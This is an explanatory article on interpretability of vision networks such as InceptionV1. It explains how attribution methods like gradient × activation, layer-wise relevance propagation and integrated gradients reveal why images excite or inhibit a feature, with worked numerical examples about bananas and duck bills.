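# Explaining why images activate or suppress a neural network feature by comparing attributions across many images

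## What a feature is and what needs explaining

A vision network is a neural network that takes an image and usually returns a score for each of a fixed set of categories, such as "banana" or "goldfish". It computes many thousands of intermediate numbers between the pixels and the scores. Some of these rise when the image contains something a person can name, like a curve, a patch of fur or a wheel, and researchers call them features. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute, have mostly described a feature by collecting the images that raise it most. They have done less work on why a given image raises or lowers it. For this they use attribution, which scores how much each earlier part of the network contributed to the feature's response to one image. They compare these scores across hundreds or thousands of images to try to find out whether the images raise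 or lower the feature for one reason or several.

### From pixels to activations

Much of the research on features uses InceptionV1, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) called GoogLeNet in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*. It takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers in all, and outputs a score for each of 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network has 22 layers with trainable weights, and each layer computes its numbers from those of the layers before it.

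Most of these layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of weights learned in training. The network slides each filter across the layer's input. At every position, it multiplies the values under the filter by the filter's weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, one for each position, and this grid is called a channel. Researchers use "unit" and "neuron" for a single number in the grid and often for the whole channel, since every position shares the same weights.

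The first layer of InceptionV1 has 64 channels, each a grid of 112 by 112 positions. Deeper layers have smaller grids and more channels. The layer called mixed3b has 480 channels of 28 by 28 positions, and near the end of the network there are 1,024 channels of 7 by 7 positions. A unit in an early layer depends on a small patch of the image, its receptive field, while a unit in a late layer can depend on most of the image. Finally, the network averages each of the 1,024 channels over its positions and computes the category scores from these averages.

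A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, follows every convolution. It keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The value before this step is the pre-activation. Without a step like this, the stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. The ReLU also loses information, because pre-activations of −1 and −50 both become 0.

### A feature as a direction

At one position in mixed3b, an image produces a list of 480 numbers, one per channel. Such a list is a point in a space with 480 dimensions, the layer's activation space. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, define a feature as a vector **v** in this space and its activation for an image x as

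f_v(x) = f_l(x) · **v**

Here f_l(x) is the list of numbers that layer l produces for the image, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. For example, if a layer has three channels and an image produces the values (2, 0, 5), the vector (0, 0, 1) gives 5, the value of the third channel. A single unit is therefore a feature in this sense. The vector (0.6, 0, 0.8) combines two channels and gives 1.2 + 4 = 5.2. The activation can be negative if it is computed from layer l before its ReLU.

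Mixtures are worth including because they can be as meaningful as single units. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) added a unit for black-and-white images to a unit for mosaics and got a direction that responds to black-and-white mosaics. They also tried random directions, which often seemed interpretable, though less often than single units did. The difference probably arises because the ReLU acts on each unit separately, which favors features that line up with single units.

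This definition is deliberately minimal. Any vector counts as a feature, whether or not a person can say what it responds to. Researchers have not agreed on a more specific definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three: any function of the input, any property that humans understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They tentatively favour the third. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) use the second in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a study of language models. The minimal definition is enough for explaining a response, because one can ask why a feature's activation rose without knowing what, if anything, the feature represents.

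Some features do stand for something. The best studied are the curve detectors of InceptionV1, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) discuss in *Zoom In*. The ImageNet images that most strongly activate one of these units reliably contain a curve at one orientation. When the researchers rotated those images, that unit responded less and the unit for the next orientation responded more. They also set the weights by hand, following their account of how the detector works, and largely reproduced its behaviour. They acknowledge that this evidence does not rule out some rare second kind of image that also activates the unit.

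### Two zeros with different causes

Suppose a network has a "banana" feature. It should return a high value for bananas and zero for everything else, including grey walls and duck bills. Duck bills are harder to exclude because they are also yellow and curved. Hamblin and colleagues use bananas and duck bills to ask how a network keeps a feature from activating for the wrong thing.

Suppose the feature depends on three earlier units, which respond to yellow, curved outlines and feathers, with weights of +2, +2 and −3 respectively.

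| Image | Yellow | Curve | Feathers | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 + 4 − 0 = 8 | 8 |
| Grey wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Duck's bill | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 + 2 − 6 = 0 | 0 |

The wall and the duck's bill give the same output, and in this example even the same pre-activation. But the wall contains nothing relevant to the feature, while the bill contains strong evidence for a banana and equally strong evidence against. If we delete the connection from the feather unit, the output for the wall is still 0, but the output for the bill becomes 6, nearly as much as for a real banana. To predict how the network will behave after such a change, or on a duck whose feathers are outside the picture, we need to know the terms of the sum as well as its total.

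A high activation also doesn't show which earlier units caused it. InceptionV1 contains units that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues traced their inputs and found two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other before both feed the later unit. A photograph of a left-facing head and one of a right-facing head can therefore produce the same high value through largely different earlier units.

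### Example images and synthetic images

The two older ways of explaining a feature both show images that activate it strongly. The simpler way is to run the network on a dataset, such as the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, sort the images by activation, and look at the top of the list. The images are real and usually varied, and one can also inspect the middle and bottom of the ranking. But a photograph contains many things at once, so if every top image shows a dog on grass, the ranking does not show whether the feature depends on the dog, the grass or both.

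Feature visualisation instead creates an image by optimisation. It starts from random noise and calculates, for every pixel, how a small change would alter the activation. It then shifts all the pixels in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats; the images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 such steps. In symbols, the method searches for

x* = arg max [ f_v(x) − λR(x) ]

where R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the search adds only what raises the activation, the result separates causes from things that merely accompany them.

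Without the penalty or some substitute for it, the search ends in fine-grained noise that activates the feature strongly but resembles nothing. Some researchers have blurred the image at every step, or shifted and rotated it slightly so that only robust patterns survive. Others have confined the search to images from a second, generative network, but then they can't tell which network a given detail came from. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) found that the usual methods without a generative network still failed on large modern models. Its method splits the image into waves of different frequencies, fixes the strength of each wave at its average in natural photographs, and lets the search change only how the waves line up.

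A single synthetic image can also mislead. For one unit in a middle layer of InceptionV1, optimisation produced eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the top of a dog's head. *Feature Visualization* then added a term that pushes several synthetic images to differ from one another. Some of the resulting images had no eyes, and the common element was fur. The dataset images were consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

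Even together, the two methods show only which images activate a feature. They do not identify the earlier units through which a particular image affected the feature, so they cannot establish that two images affected it for the same reason. They also concentrate on high activations, as nearly all interpretability tools do according to Hamblin and colleagues, and a feature's top images will never include the duck. Attribution starts with a given image and tries to explain the feature's response to it. Its familiar form produces a heatmap over the pixels, which, as Fel and colleagues object, shows where the important region is but not what the network detected there. Attributing the response to the units of an earlier layer partly addresses this objection, provided that someone can interpret those units.

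### Neurons with several kinds of preferred image

Whether images activate a neuron for the same reason matters most when the neuron responds to more than one kind of thing. A *faceted* neuron responds to several related things. For example, the output neuron for "grocery store" has to respond both to rows of fruit and to a shopfront seen from the car park, which look very different but belong to one category.

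A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation confirms that it detects each of these rather than some subtle property they share. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) reports a neuron in another network that responds to lipstick and to boars.

In *superposition*, a layer stores more features than it has units by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Olah and colleagues found a unit in InceptionV1 that detects cars from windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs. This works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, because overlap does harm only when it makes one feature look like another.

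Whether a neuron is faceted or polysemantic is a matter of judgement. Dreyer and colleagues show a neuron that responds to white spots on dark round objects and to white spots on birds' wings, and this neuron could be classed as either. Olah and colleagues use "multifaceted" for both kinds. The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units and so cannot give each feature its own unit. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks, but cautioned that it is unclear how much carries over to real networks.

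Researchers recognised early that one neuron can respond strongly to several kinds of image. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) developed a method to visualise each kind, or facet, separately. For a category such as "bell pepper", they took the roughly 1,300 training images and described each by the 4,096 activations of a late layer. They projected these activations onto a plane and divided them into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 images nearest the centre and started optimisation from that average instead of random noise. This produced one synthetic image per facet, such as a single red pepper, a group of them, or green peppers on the plant. They also applied the procedure to inner neurons and found several facets at every layer, with more in higher layers.

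These clusters group images that the network represents similarly overall, but those images may not activate the neuron for the same reason. A layer's activations reflect everything in the picture. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Two images that activate this neuron can have very different layer activations just because one contains an aeroplane or a boat, which is irrelevant to the neuron. Attributions are specific to the neuron, and in their tests, distances between attributions matched the visual similarity of the relevant image regions better than distances between activations did.

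### From images to reasons

The procedure for comparing attributions instead of activations has five steps. The first is to choose the images, which limits what the later steps can find. Dreyer and colleagues take the 100 images with the highest activation, which can reveal several reasons for a high response but none for a low one. Hamblin and colleagues start from 100,000 images and keep the 10,000 with the largest attributions, whether these raise or lower the feature's activation, so the set can include images like the duck's bill.

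The second step computes an attribution vector for each chosen image, which is a list with one score for every unit of an earlier layer. The third compares these lists by measuring the distances between them or by drawing a map that places similar lists close together. The fourth divides the lists into groups. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, give the example of a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans, for which they would expect three groups. They expect this because, like Dreyer and colleagues, they assume that different kinds of content reach the same unit through different earlier units.

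The fifth step tests the result. Dreyer and colleagues use a separate image model, CLIP, to check whether the images within a group look alike. Bağcı and colleagues replace the unit with one subunit per group, dividing the unit's weights so that the subunits' responses always add up to the original response. Visual likeness is the weaker test, because images can look alike to an observer even if the network processes them differently.

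## The attribution vector and when it adds up to the activation

An attribution vector gives each element of an earlier layer, called the source layer, a score for its effect on a feature's activation. The attribution is *complete* if the scores add up to the activation. If the activation is 7 but the scores add up to 3, the vector doesn't account for the other 4, and two images with similar vectors might still differ in that missing part.

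### Replacing the weight with a gradient

The definition comes from the simplest possible network, a single weighted sum:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Input i contributes wᵢxᵢ, and the contributions add up to y. The weight wᵢ is also the partial derivative of y with respect to xᵢ, the rate at which y changes when only xᵢ changes. The gradient, ∇y, is the vector of these rates, so y = ∇y · x.

In a deep network, many paths run from an early unit to the target feature, and no single weight describes them all. But the gradient still exists, and backpropagation, the procedure used in training, computes it cheaply. Hamblin and colleagues therefore put the gradient in the place of the weight:

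S_l(x, f_v) = ∇f_v(x) ⊙ h_l

Here h_l is the list of activations that the image x produces in source layer l, the gradient is with respect to those activations, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The result is the attribution vector, and E_l is the sum of its scores. Most researchers call this method gradient × activation, or gradient × input when the source layer is the pixels.

### One feature and four images

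Suppose a banana feature takes input from four upstream channels, which respond to yellow, curves, stalks and duck eyes. Its weights on these channels are 2, 1, 1 and −4, and it has no bias.

| Image | Upstream activations (yellow, curve, stalk, eye) | Attribution vector | Sum, equal to the pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow banana | (2, 2, 1, 0) | (4, 2, 1, 0) | 7 |
| Green banana | (0, 3, 2, 0) | (0, 3, 2, 0) | 5 |
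| Duck's bill | (2, 1, 0, 1.5) | (4, 1, 0, −6) | −1 |
| Grey wall | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The two bananas have similar totals for partly different reasons, since colour contributes more than half of the yellow banana's 7 and none of the green banana's 5. The bill and the wall both have an activation of 0 after the ReLU, but their attribution vectors are very different.

The gradient alone would not show any of this, because it is (2, 1, 1, −4) for all four images, including the wall, which has no eye in it. A gradient measures sensitivity, meaning how the feature would respond to a small change, whereas an attribution measures what the elements present in the image contributed. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments. One returns 1.05 dollars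 per dollar and the other returns 10. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar should compare these rates and choose the second. But if the investor had already put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributed 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars.

Upstream activations are also a poor substitute for attributions. In the picture of the duck's bill, the yellow channel is more active than the eye channel (2 against 1.5), but the eye channel has a larger effect on the feature (−6, against +4 for yellow). The choice can also change which images count as alike. The yellow banana is closer to the duck's bill (a distance of 2.06) than to the green banana (2.45) when measured by upstream activations, but closer to the green banana (4.24 against 6.16) when measured by attributions. For a single layer, attribution scales each channel's axis by that channel's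 weight, so a channel with a weight of zero doesn't affect the distances.

The example attributes the pre-activation, which matters for images like the duck's bill. The bill's pre-activation is −1, where the ReLU outputs 0 and is flat, so the gradient of the feature's value *after* the ReLU is zero with respect to every channel. Attributing that value would give the bill an attribution vector of all zeros, like the wall's. Explaining why a feature did not activate therefore requires the gradient of its pre-activation.

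### Exact for one layer, approximate further back

If the source layer is directly below the target feature, no approximation is needed. Bağcı and colleagues write a unit's pre-activation as W · q + b, where q is the vector of activations in the layer below, W is the unit's weights and b is its bias. Their contribution vector is W ⊙ q, the elementwise product of the weights and activations, which doesn't require a gradient. This works for convolutional layers and for the MLP layers of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

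If a feature has a bias, the scores sum to the pre-activation minus the bias. If the banana feature had a bias of −2, it would return 5 for the yellow banana, but its attribution vector would still be (4, 2, 1, 0), which sums to 7. This gap would be the same for every image, so it would not affect comparisons between attribution vectors.

At earlier layers, the gap between the summed scores and the activation varies from image to image, because a bias contributes to the gap only when its ReLU is on. Suppose the yellow channel's value is ReLU(3p − 4), where p is the value of an earlier unit that responds to warm colours. For the yellow banana, p is 2, so the yellow channel returns 2 and adds 4 to the feature. The gradient of the feature with respect to p is 2 × 3 = 6, and multiplying by p gives a score of 12. The score is 8 too high because it leaves out the bias of −4 times the weight of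 2. For the wall, suppose p is 1. Then 3p − 4 is negative and the ReLU is off, so both the score and the missing bias term are zero.

In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), Srinivas and Fleuret proved the general form of this. For any ReLU network,

f = ∇ₓf · x + ∇_b f · b

where b lists every bias in the network. Gradient × input gives the first term and leaves out the second. In a network without biases the second term vanishes and the attribution is complete. One can see why by doubling the input: every intermediate number doubles, every ReLU stays on or off as before, and the output doubles too. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, write that gradient × input is complete only for linear functions. That is too strict, because a ReLU network without biases is not linear as a whole.

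The missing term also explains a failure called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1 but the gradient is 0, so gradient × input gives x no credit. The decomposition above gives all the credit to a bias, the constant 1 at the front of the formula. The arithmetic is correct, but most people would say that x caused the rise.

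### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, builds completeness in from the start. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begin by giving the target unit a relevance equal to its own output. Each unit k then passes its relevance R_k down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

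R_{i←k} = R_k · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σ_h a_h w_hk

Here aᵢ is the activation of lower unit i and wᵢₖ is its weight into unit k. Each lower unit adds up the relevance it receives and passes the sum down, until the relevance reaches the source layer. The shares at each step add up to one, so the total relevance stays constant. The yellow banana's relevance of 7 is split in shares of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, which recovers the scores 4, 2 and 1.

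One must also decide how to treat biases. If a bias keeps its share of the attribution, the units' scores no longer sum to the output. Dividing the bias among the inputs, as Bach and colleagues do in a small linear example, restores the total, but each input's score then includes an amount that the input did not contribute.

Scores can add up to the correct total without being sensible. Bach and colleagues describe LRP as a set of constraints that many different rules can satisfy, including a bad one they construct, which divides the output in proportion to the absolute value of each contribution. For the duck's bill, this rule would give −0.36 to yellow, −0.09 to curve, 0 to stalk and −0.55 to the eye. The scores add up to −1 as they should, but yellow's negative score would make it evidence against a banana.

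For ReLU networks, LRP's basic rule gives the same attributions as gradient × activation. LRP multiplies by the ratio of a ReLU's output to its input, which equals the ReLU's derivative. Both are 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Ancona and colleagues show that the equivalence fails for other activation functions such as the sigmoid, where LRP gave poor attributions in their tests. Dreyer and colleagues rely on this equivalence when they default to gradient × activation, which they describe as a simple variant of LRP. Other LRP rules, such as one that amplifies positive contributions, give different attributions.

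Even where the two methods agree in theory, the gradient form is safer to compute. The LRP formula divides by the sum of the contributions, which is close to zero when strong evidence for and against a feature nearly cancels. If the eye channel in the duck picture had a value of 1.25 instead of 1.5, the contributions would be 4, 1, 0 and −5, and LRP would divide by zero. The usual fix is to add a small number ε to the magnitude of the denominator. But the target's relevance is also zero in this case, so every score would be zero and the duck's bill would again get the same score as the wall. Gradient × activation still gives (4, 1, 0, −5). *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out more generally that ε is somewhat arbitrary and distorts the result most when the denominator is small.

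### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, deals with saturation by looking at more than one point. It starts from a baseline x′, an input meant to contain no information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual image, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

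IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the saturation example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, the full change in the output. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), because summing a function's rate of change along a path gives its total change. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that in networks with ReLU or max operations, the gradient may not exist at every point of the path.

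The guarantee is therefore about the difference from a baseline that we choose. A pixel with the same value as in the baseline always gets a score of zero, so with a black baseline, a cat's black fur scores zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black baseline for object recognition because it signifies the absence of objects, and advise checking that the network's output for it is near zero. Sarpong and Commey object that black pixels can be informative. We also choose the path from the baseline to the image, and other paths give the same total but divide it differently among the pixels.

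Averaging along a path can also make similar computations look different. Srinivas and Fleuret give a function of two inputs that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. The points (4, 4) and (1.5, 1.5) both fall under the second formula, which weights x₁ three times as heavily as x₂. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives (10, 6) for the first point and (2.5, 3.5) for the second, so the more important input appears to change. Gradient × input gives (12, 4) and (4.5, 1.5), a ratio of three to one both times. The function is artificial, but the difference matters when grouping images by how the network processed them.

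The other drawback is the amount of computation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations per image usually bring the sum to within 5% of its target. Hamblin and colleagues begin their map with 100,000 images, which would take 12.8 million evaluations at 128 per image, compared with 100,000 for gradient × activation. A variant called conductance extends the method to hidden units by tracing how much of the change from baseline to image passes through each one. The conductances of a whole layer also add up to f(x) − f(x′).

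| Method | What the scores add up to | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weight × activation | The pre-activation minus the bias, exactly | Works only for the layer directly below |
| Gradient × activation | The activation, if no biases lie in between; otherwise an approximation | One backward pass; leaves out bias terms and can miss saturated inputs |
| LRP | The activation, if biases take no share | One backward pass; depends on the rule, and unstable when contributions cancel |
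| Integrated gradients | The activation minus its value at the baseline | Typically 20–300 backward passes; depends on the baseline and the path |

In networks without biases, gradient × input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give identical scores. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) proved this in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* and measured how much the two methods' pixel scores differ in ordinary networks. The average relative difference was 79% for AlexNet, 98% for VGG16 and 94% for ResNet-50, three standard image classifiers. When they trained the same networks without biases, the difference fell to between 0 and 1.2%, and top-five accuracy (how often the correct category is among the network's five highest-ranked answers) dropped by less than 1.5 percentage points. Biases therefore account for almost all of the disagreement. However, removing them produces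 a different network, so it does not help explain an existing one.

Hesse and colleagues also compared the methods by blurring the pixels that each ranked as least important and measuring how much of the correct category's score remained. On the ordinary AlexNet, the average score was 7.57 with integrated gradients, 3.62 with the plain gradient and 3.68 with a random ranking. This result supports treating sensitivity and attribution as different, although the plain gradient clearly beat the random ranking on another of their four measures.

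### How nearly complete the sums are in practice

Gradient × activation takes little enough compute to use for comparing many images, but it is an approximation. Hamblin and colleagues used several networks to test how much accuracy it loses. They chose 20 output categories at random and ran the whole ImageNet validation set through each network. For each image they recorded the 20 logits, the network's raw category scores before it converts them to probabilities. They then computed the summed attribution E_l at every ReLU layer and at the pixels, and measured how well it correlated with the logit across images.

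The correlation was close to its maximum of 1 through most of the layers. It weakened in the earliest layers and fell sharply at the pixels. A second measure, which compares only the rank order of the images, gave nearly the same result. The correlation was also much lower in networks with batch normalisation, an operation that rescales each channel using its mean and spread.

Hamblin and colleagues give two reasons why earlier studies found this kind of attribution to be incomplete. First, those studies often started from a category's probability. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, flattens out as a probability approaches 1, so the gradient shrinks towards zero. Starting from the logit avoids this. Second, the studies ended at the pixels, whose intensities have a highly nonlinear relationship to what later layers represent. An active "wheel" unit is evidence of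 a wheel, and an activation of zero means no wheel was detected, but a pixel value of zero is just a colour. Doubling a picture's brightness also does not double the evidence that it shows a wheel.

The missing bias terms help explain the rest of the pattern. Across one linear layer, the gap between the sum and the activation is the same for every image, so it cannot lower a correlation. Each further ReLU layer adds biases whose effect depends on which units are on, so the gap varies more from image to image. Batch normalisation makes this worse. In a trained network it subtracts a fixed mean μ from each channel and divides by a fixed spread σ, so apart from a further learned scale and shift, it acts as a weight of 1/σ and a bias of −μ/σ. If μ is 10 and σ is 2, an incoming value of 12 becomes 1, but gradient × activation gives it a score of ½ × 12 = 6 because it omits the bias of −5. Srinivas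 and Fleuret observed that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

A high correlation is weaker than completeness, because the correlation would still be perfect if the summed attribution were always twice the logit plus 10. Hamblin and colleagues acknowledge that the overall scale does not matter for their purpose of selecting images with large positive and negative scores. They also tested only logits, so the result may not hold for features in the middle of a network. They do report a good match between sum and activation for one such feature, a curve detector in InceptionV1, but they computed its attributions at the layer directly before it, where theory predicts a good match anyway. Testing the sum also cannot show whether the method divided the credit correctly among the units. That requires other checks, such as comparing the scores with those from a network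 with randomised weights.

Completeness may also make little difference to how useful an attribution looks to a person. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) describes a ResNet-50 whose biases the researchers gradually reduced to zero while keeping over 99% of its performance. The best heatmaps from this network were no better than those from the original. Errors in the attributions could matter more when a procedure calculates distances between attribution vectors, because it uses the numbers themselves rather than a person's view of a heatmap.

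### Choosing the source layer

The layer directly below the target is the safest choice, and both Dreyer and colleagues and Bağcı and colleagues use it. Its scores add up to the activation apart from a constant, and even batch normalisation adds only a constant if no ReLU comes between. In a single linear layer, a unit's score also equals the amount the activation would fall if that unit were set to zero. For example, deleting the eye channel raises the feature's value for the duck's bill by 6, from −1 to 5. One cannot rely on this interpretation for layers further back, because Ancona and colleagues proved that scores predict the effect of deleting every possible group of inputs only if the model behaves linearly.

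The drawback is that the units directly below are often nearly as complex as the target. Learning that a dog unit responded because of two other dog units may not be very informative. Going back several layers gives simpler elements, such as edges and textures, but makes the approximation rougher. Dreyer and colleagues chose the adjacent layer for simplicity and left clustering on longer chains of units to future work.

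Anyone can look at pixels, but attribution scores are least reliable at the pixel level. In Inception V3, a later relative of InceptionV1, Ancona and colleagues found that gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even whether a pixel's contribution was positive or negative. This is a serious problem for explaining why a feature did not activate, because that explanation depends on the negative scores.

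Every path from the image to the target should also pass through the source layer. Many networks have shortcuts that skip layers, and InceptionV1 has parallel branches. If the source layer covers only one branch, the sum leaves out what the other branches contribute to the target.

### Summing over space or over channels

When the source layer is convolutional, the attribution vector is really a three-dimensional block of numbers, with one score for each channel at each position. For the layer mixed3b in InceptionV1, that is 480 × 28 × 28, or 376,320 scores per image. Most methods reduce it by adding up the scores in one of two ways. A block with two channels and two positions is enough to show what each way loses:

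| | Left | Right | Sum over space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge channel | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| Yellow channel | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Sum over channels | +4 | −1 | +3 |

Summing over channels leaves one number per position, which makes a heatmap. Here the heatmap shows that the left side helped and the right side slightly hurt, but it doesn't show that the right side contained both yellow, which helped, and an edge, which hurt more. Summing over space leaves one number per channel. This shows that yellow helped, but the edge channel seems irrelevant because its positive and negative effects cancel, even though they were the strongest in the image. Both summaries still add up to 3, so they are as complete as the original block.

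Hamblin and colleagues reduce the second kind of loss in their heatmaps by summing positive and negative scores separately, so that a position with strong scores of both signs does not look empty. Their maps resemble those of Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method. But Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over all positions before multiplying by the activations, so it cannot show that a channel has a positive effect in one place and a negative effect in another.

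Keeping the whole block makes images harder to compare. If a banana moves from the left of the picture to the right, its scores move to different entries, and the two attribution vectors look unrelated even though the feature responds for the same reason. Summing over space removes this problem. Bağcı and colleagues avoid it by treating each position in the target layer as a separate case with its own contribution vector. They also rescale every vector to the same length, so that a faint banana and a vivid one count as alike if the same units contributed in the same proportions. The rescaled scores no longer add up to the activation, so anyone who needs to know how strongly the feature responded has to record that separately.

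## Excitation, inhibition and images that contain both

An attribution vector has both positive and negative scores, so it can help explain why an image failed to activate a feature. A simpler approach, which needs no attributions, is to rank the images by the feature's pre-activation and look at those with the lowest values. In a network with ReLUs, however, these maximally inhibiting images are a poor guide to what suppresses the feature, although researchers often show them next to the maximally exciting images as if the two sets were opposites.

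Suppression deserves a good explanation because about half the weights in a typical deep network are negative, as Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) point out in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*. Accounts that build a feature out of its parts, such as a rabbit detector made from detectors for ears, legs and eyes, leave out the negative weights.

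### Why the lowest activations are a poor guide

The banana feature from the previous section has weights of 2, 1, 1 and −4 on channels for yellow, curves, stalks and duck eyes. A photograph of a flock of grey ducks, with an eye value of 10 and zeros elsewhere, would have a pre-activation of −40. It would rank far below the duck's bill, which has a pre-activation of −1 and would rank close to the grey wall. But the ReLU turns both numbers into 0. Deleting the connection from the eye channel raises the output for the bill to 5 but leaves the output for the flock at 0, because the flock's strong inhibition had no excitation to cancel.

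Training also does little to order the images whose pre-activations are below zero. If the feature wrongly returns 3 for a duck, training can strengthen the negative weight until the pre-activation drops below zero. After that, the ReLU outputs zero whether the pre-activation is −1 or −40, so this image no longer changes the unit's weights. The most negative values are therefore largely a by-product of what the unit learned from other images.

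### Whether people can recognise inhibiting images

Hamblin and colleagues, in their study of maximally tense images, tested whether people can tell what inhibits a feature. They recruited 48 participants and used 15 features from each of three layers of InceptionV1. Participants saw examples of images that excite a feature and images that inhibit it, followed by nine new images. Their task was to find the one new image that strongly excited the feature and the one that strongly inhibited it. Random guessing would find each of them one time in nine.

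People could find the exciting image at every layer. They were significantly better at finding the inhibiting image for first-layer features than for features in later layers.

Simple arithmetic could explain the difference. A first-layer unit takes its input from pixels, which the network shifts so that dark values are negative and bright ones positive. Reversing the contrast of a patch changes the sign of every input and therefore, apart from the bias, the sign of the result. The patch that most inhibits an edge detector is the one that most excites it with the dark and light sides swapped, which is easy to recognise. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* reports that the network's first-layer edge filters almost always come in pairs with opposite weights, so an image that inhibits one member of a pair excites the other.

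A unit in a later layer takes its input from ReLUs, which never return negative numbers. The yellow banana produces upstream activations of (2, 2, 1, 0), but no image can produce the opposite, (−2, −2, −1, 0). The unit's lowest pre-activations come from images that activate its negatively weighted inputs. A unit may have dozens of such inputs, with nothing obvious in common.

The greater complexity of later features probably doesn't explain this difficulty, because it should also have made the exciting images harder to recognise, and people did not have the same trouble with those.

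### Separating excitation from inhibition

Hamblin and colleagues propose looking at images that excite and inhibit a feature at the same time. This requires splitting the sum of the attribution vector in two. If Sᵢ is the score of element i in the source layer, then

E+ = Σ max(Sᵢ, 0)  and  E− = Σ max(−Sᵢ, 0)

E+ is the excitation and E− is the inhibition, written as a positive number. If the attribution is complete, the pre-activation is E+ − E−. For the duck's bill, the attribution vector is (4, 1, 0, −6), so E+ is 5 and E− is 6.

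| Image | E+ | E− | Pre-activation | Output | Output without inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow banana | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Duck's bill | 5 | 6 | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| Flock of grey ducks | 0 | 40 | −40 | 0 | 0 |
| Grey wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns differ only for the bill. If a feature has no bias and the source layer is directly below it, removing all the negative connections changes the output from ReLU(E+ − E−) to E+. The difference is the smaller of E+ and E−. Inhibition therefore affects the output only to the extent that there is excitation to cancel, and its effect is greatest when both sums are large, as they are in a maximally tense image.

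Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez propose that inhibition makes a feature selective by stopping it from activating on images that merely resemble what it detects. They call this the inhibitory feature surround. For example, a banana feature without inhibition would detect yellow curved things in general. They tested the idea by deleting inhibitory connections in networks and report that the results support it.

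One way to find tense images is to look for large sums among images that only just fail to activate the feature. In one test, Hamblin and colleagues used images with a pre-activation between −0.5σ and 0, where σ is the standard deviation of the feature's values. (The paper prints the lower limit without its minus sign, but no number can be both above 0.5σ and below 0.) E+ and E− are nearly equal in this range, so ranking the images by either sum gives almost the same list. Slightly weaker inhibition would have let these images activate the feature, so the range should contain many of the cases that shaped the negative weights in training.

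Large sums do not guarantee that the image contains two meaningful kinds of evidence, since interference between unrelated features can produce the same pattern.

### A curve detector as an example

One of Hamblin and colleagues' main examples is a curve detector in InceptionV1, unit 379 in layer mixed3b, usually written mixed3b:379. *Curve Detectors*, a detailed study of such units, found that across a dataset this unit's average pre-activation is about −200 and its output is above zero in only 11% of cases. In the other 89%, the ReLU outputs zero no matter how close the unit came to responding.

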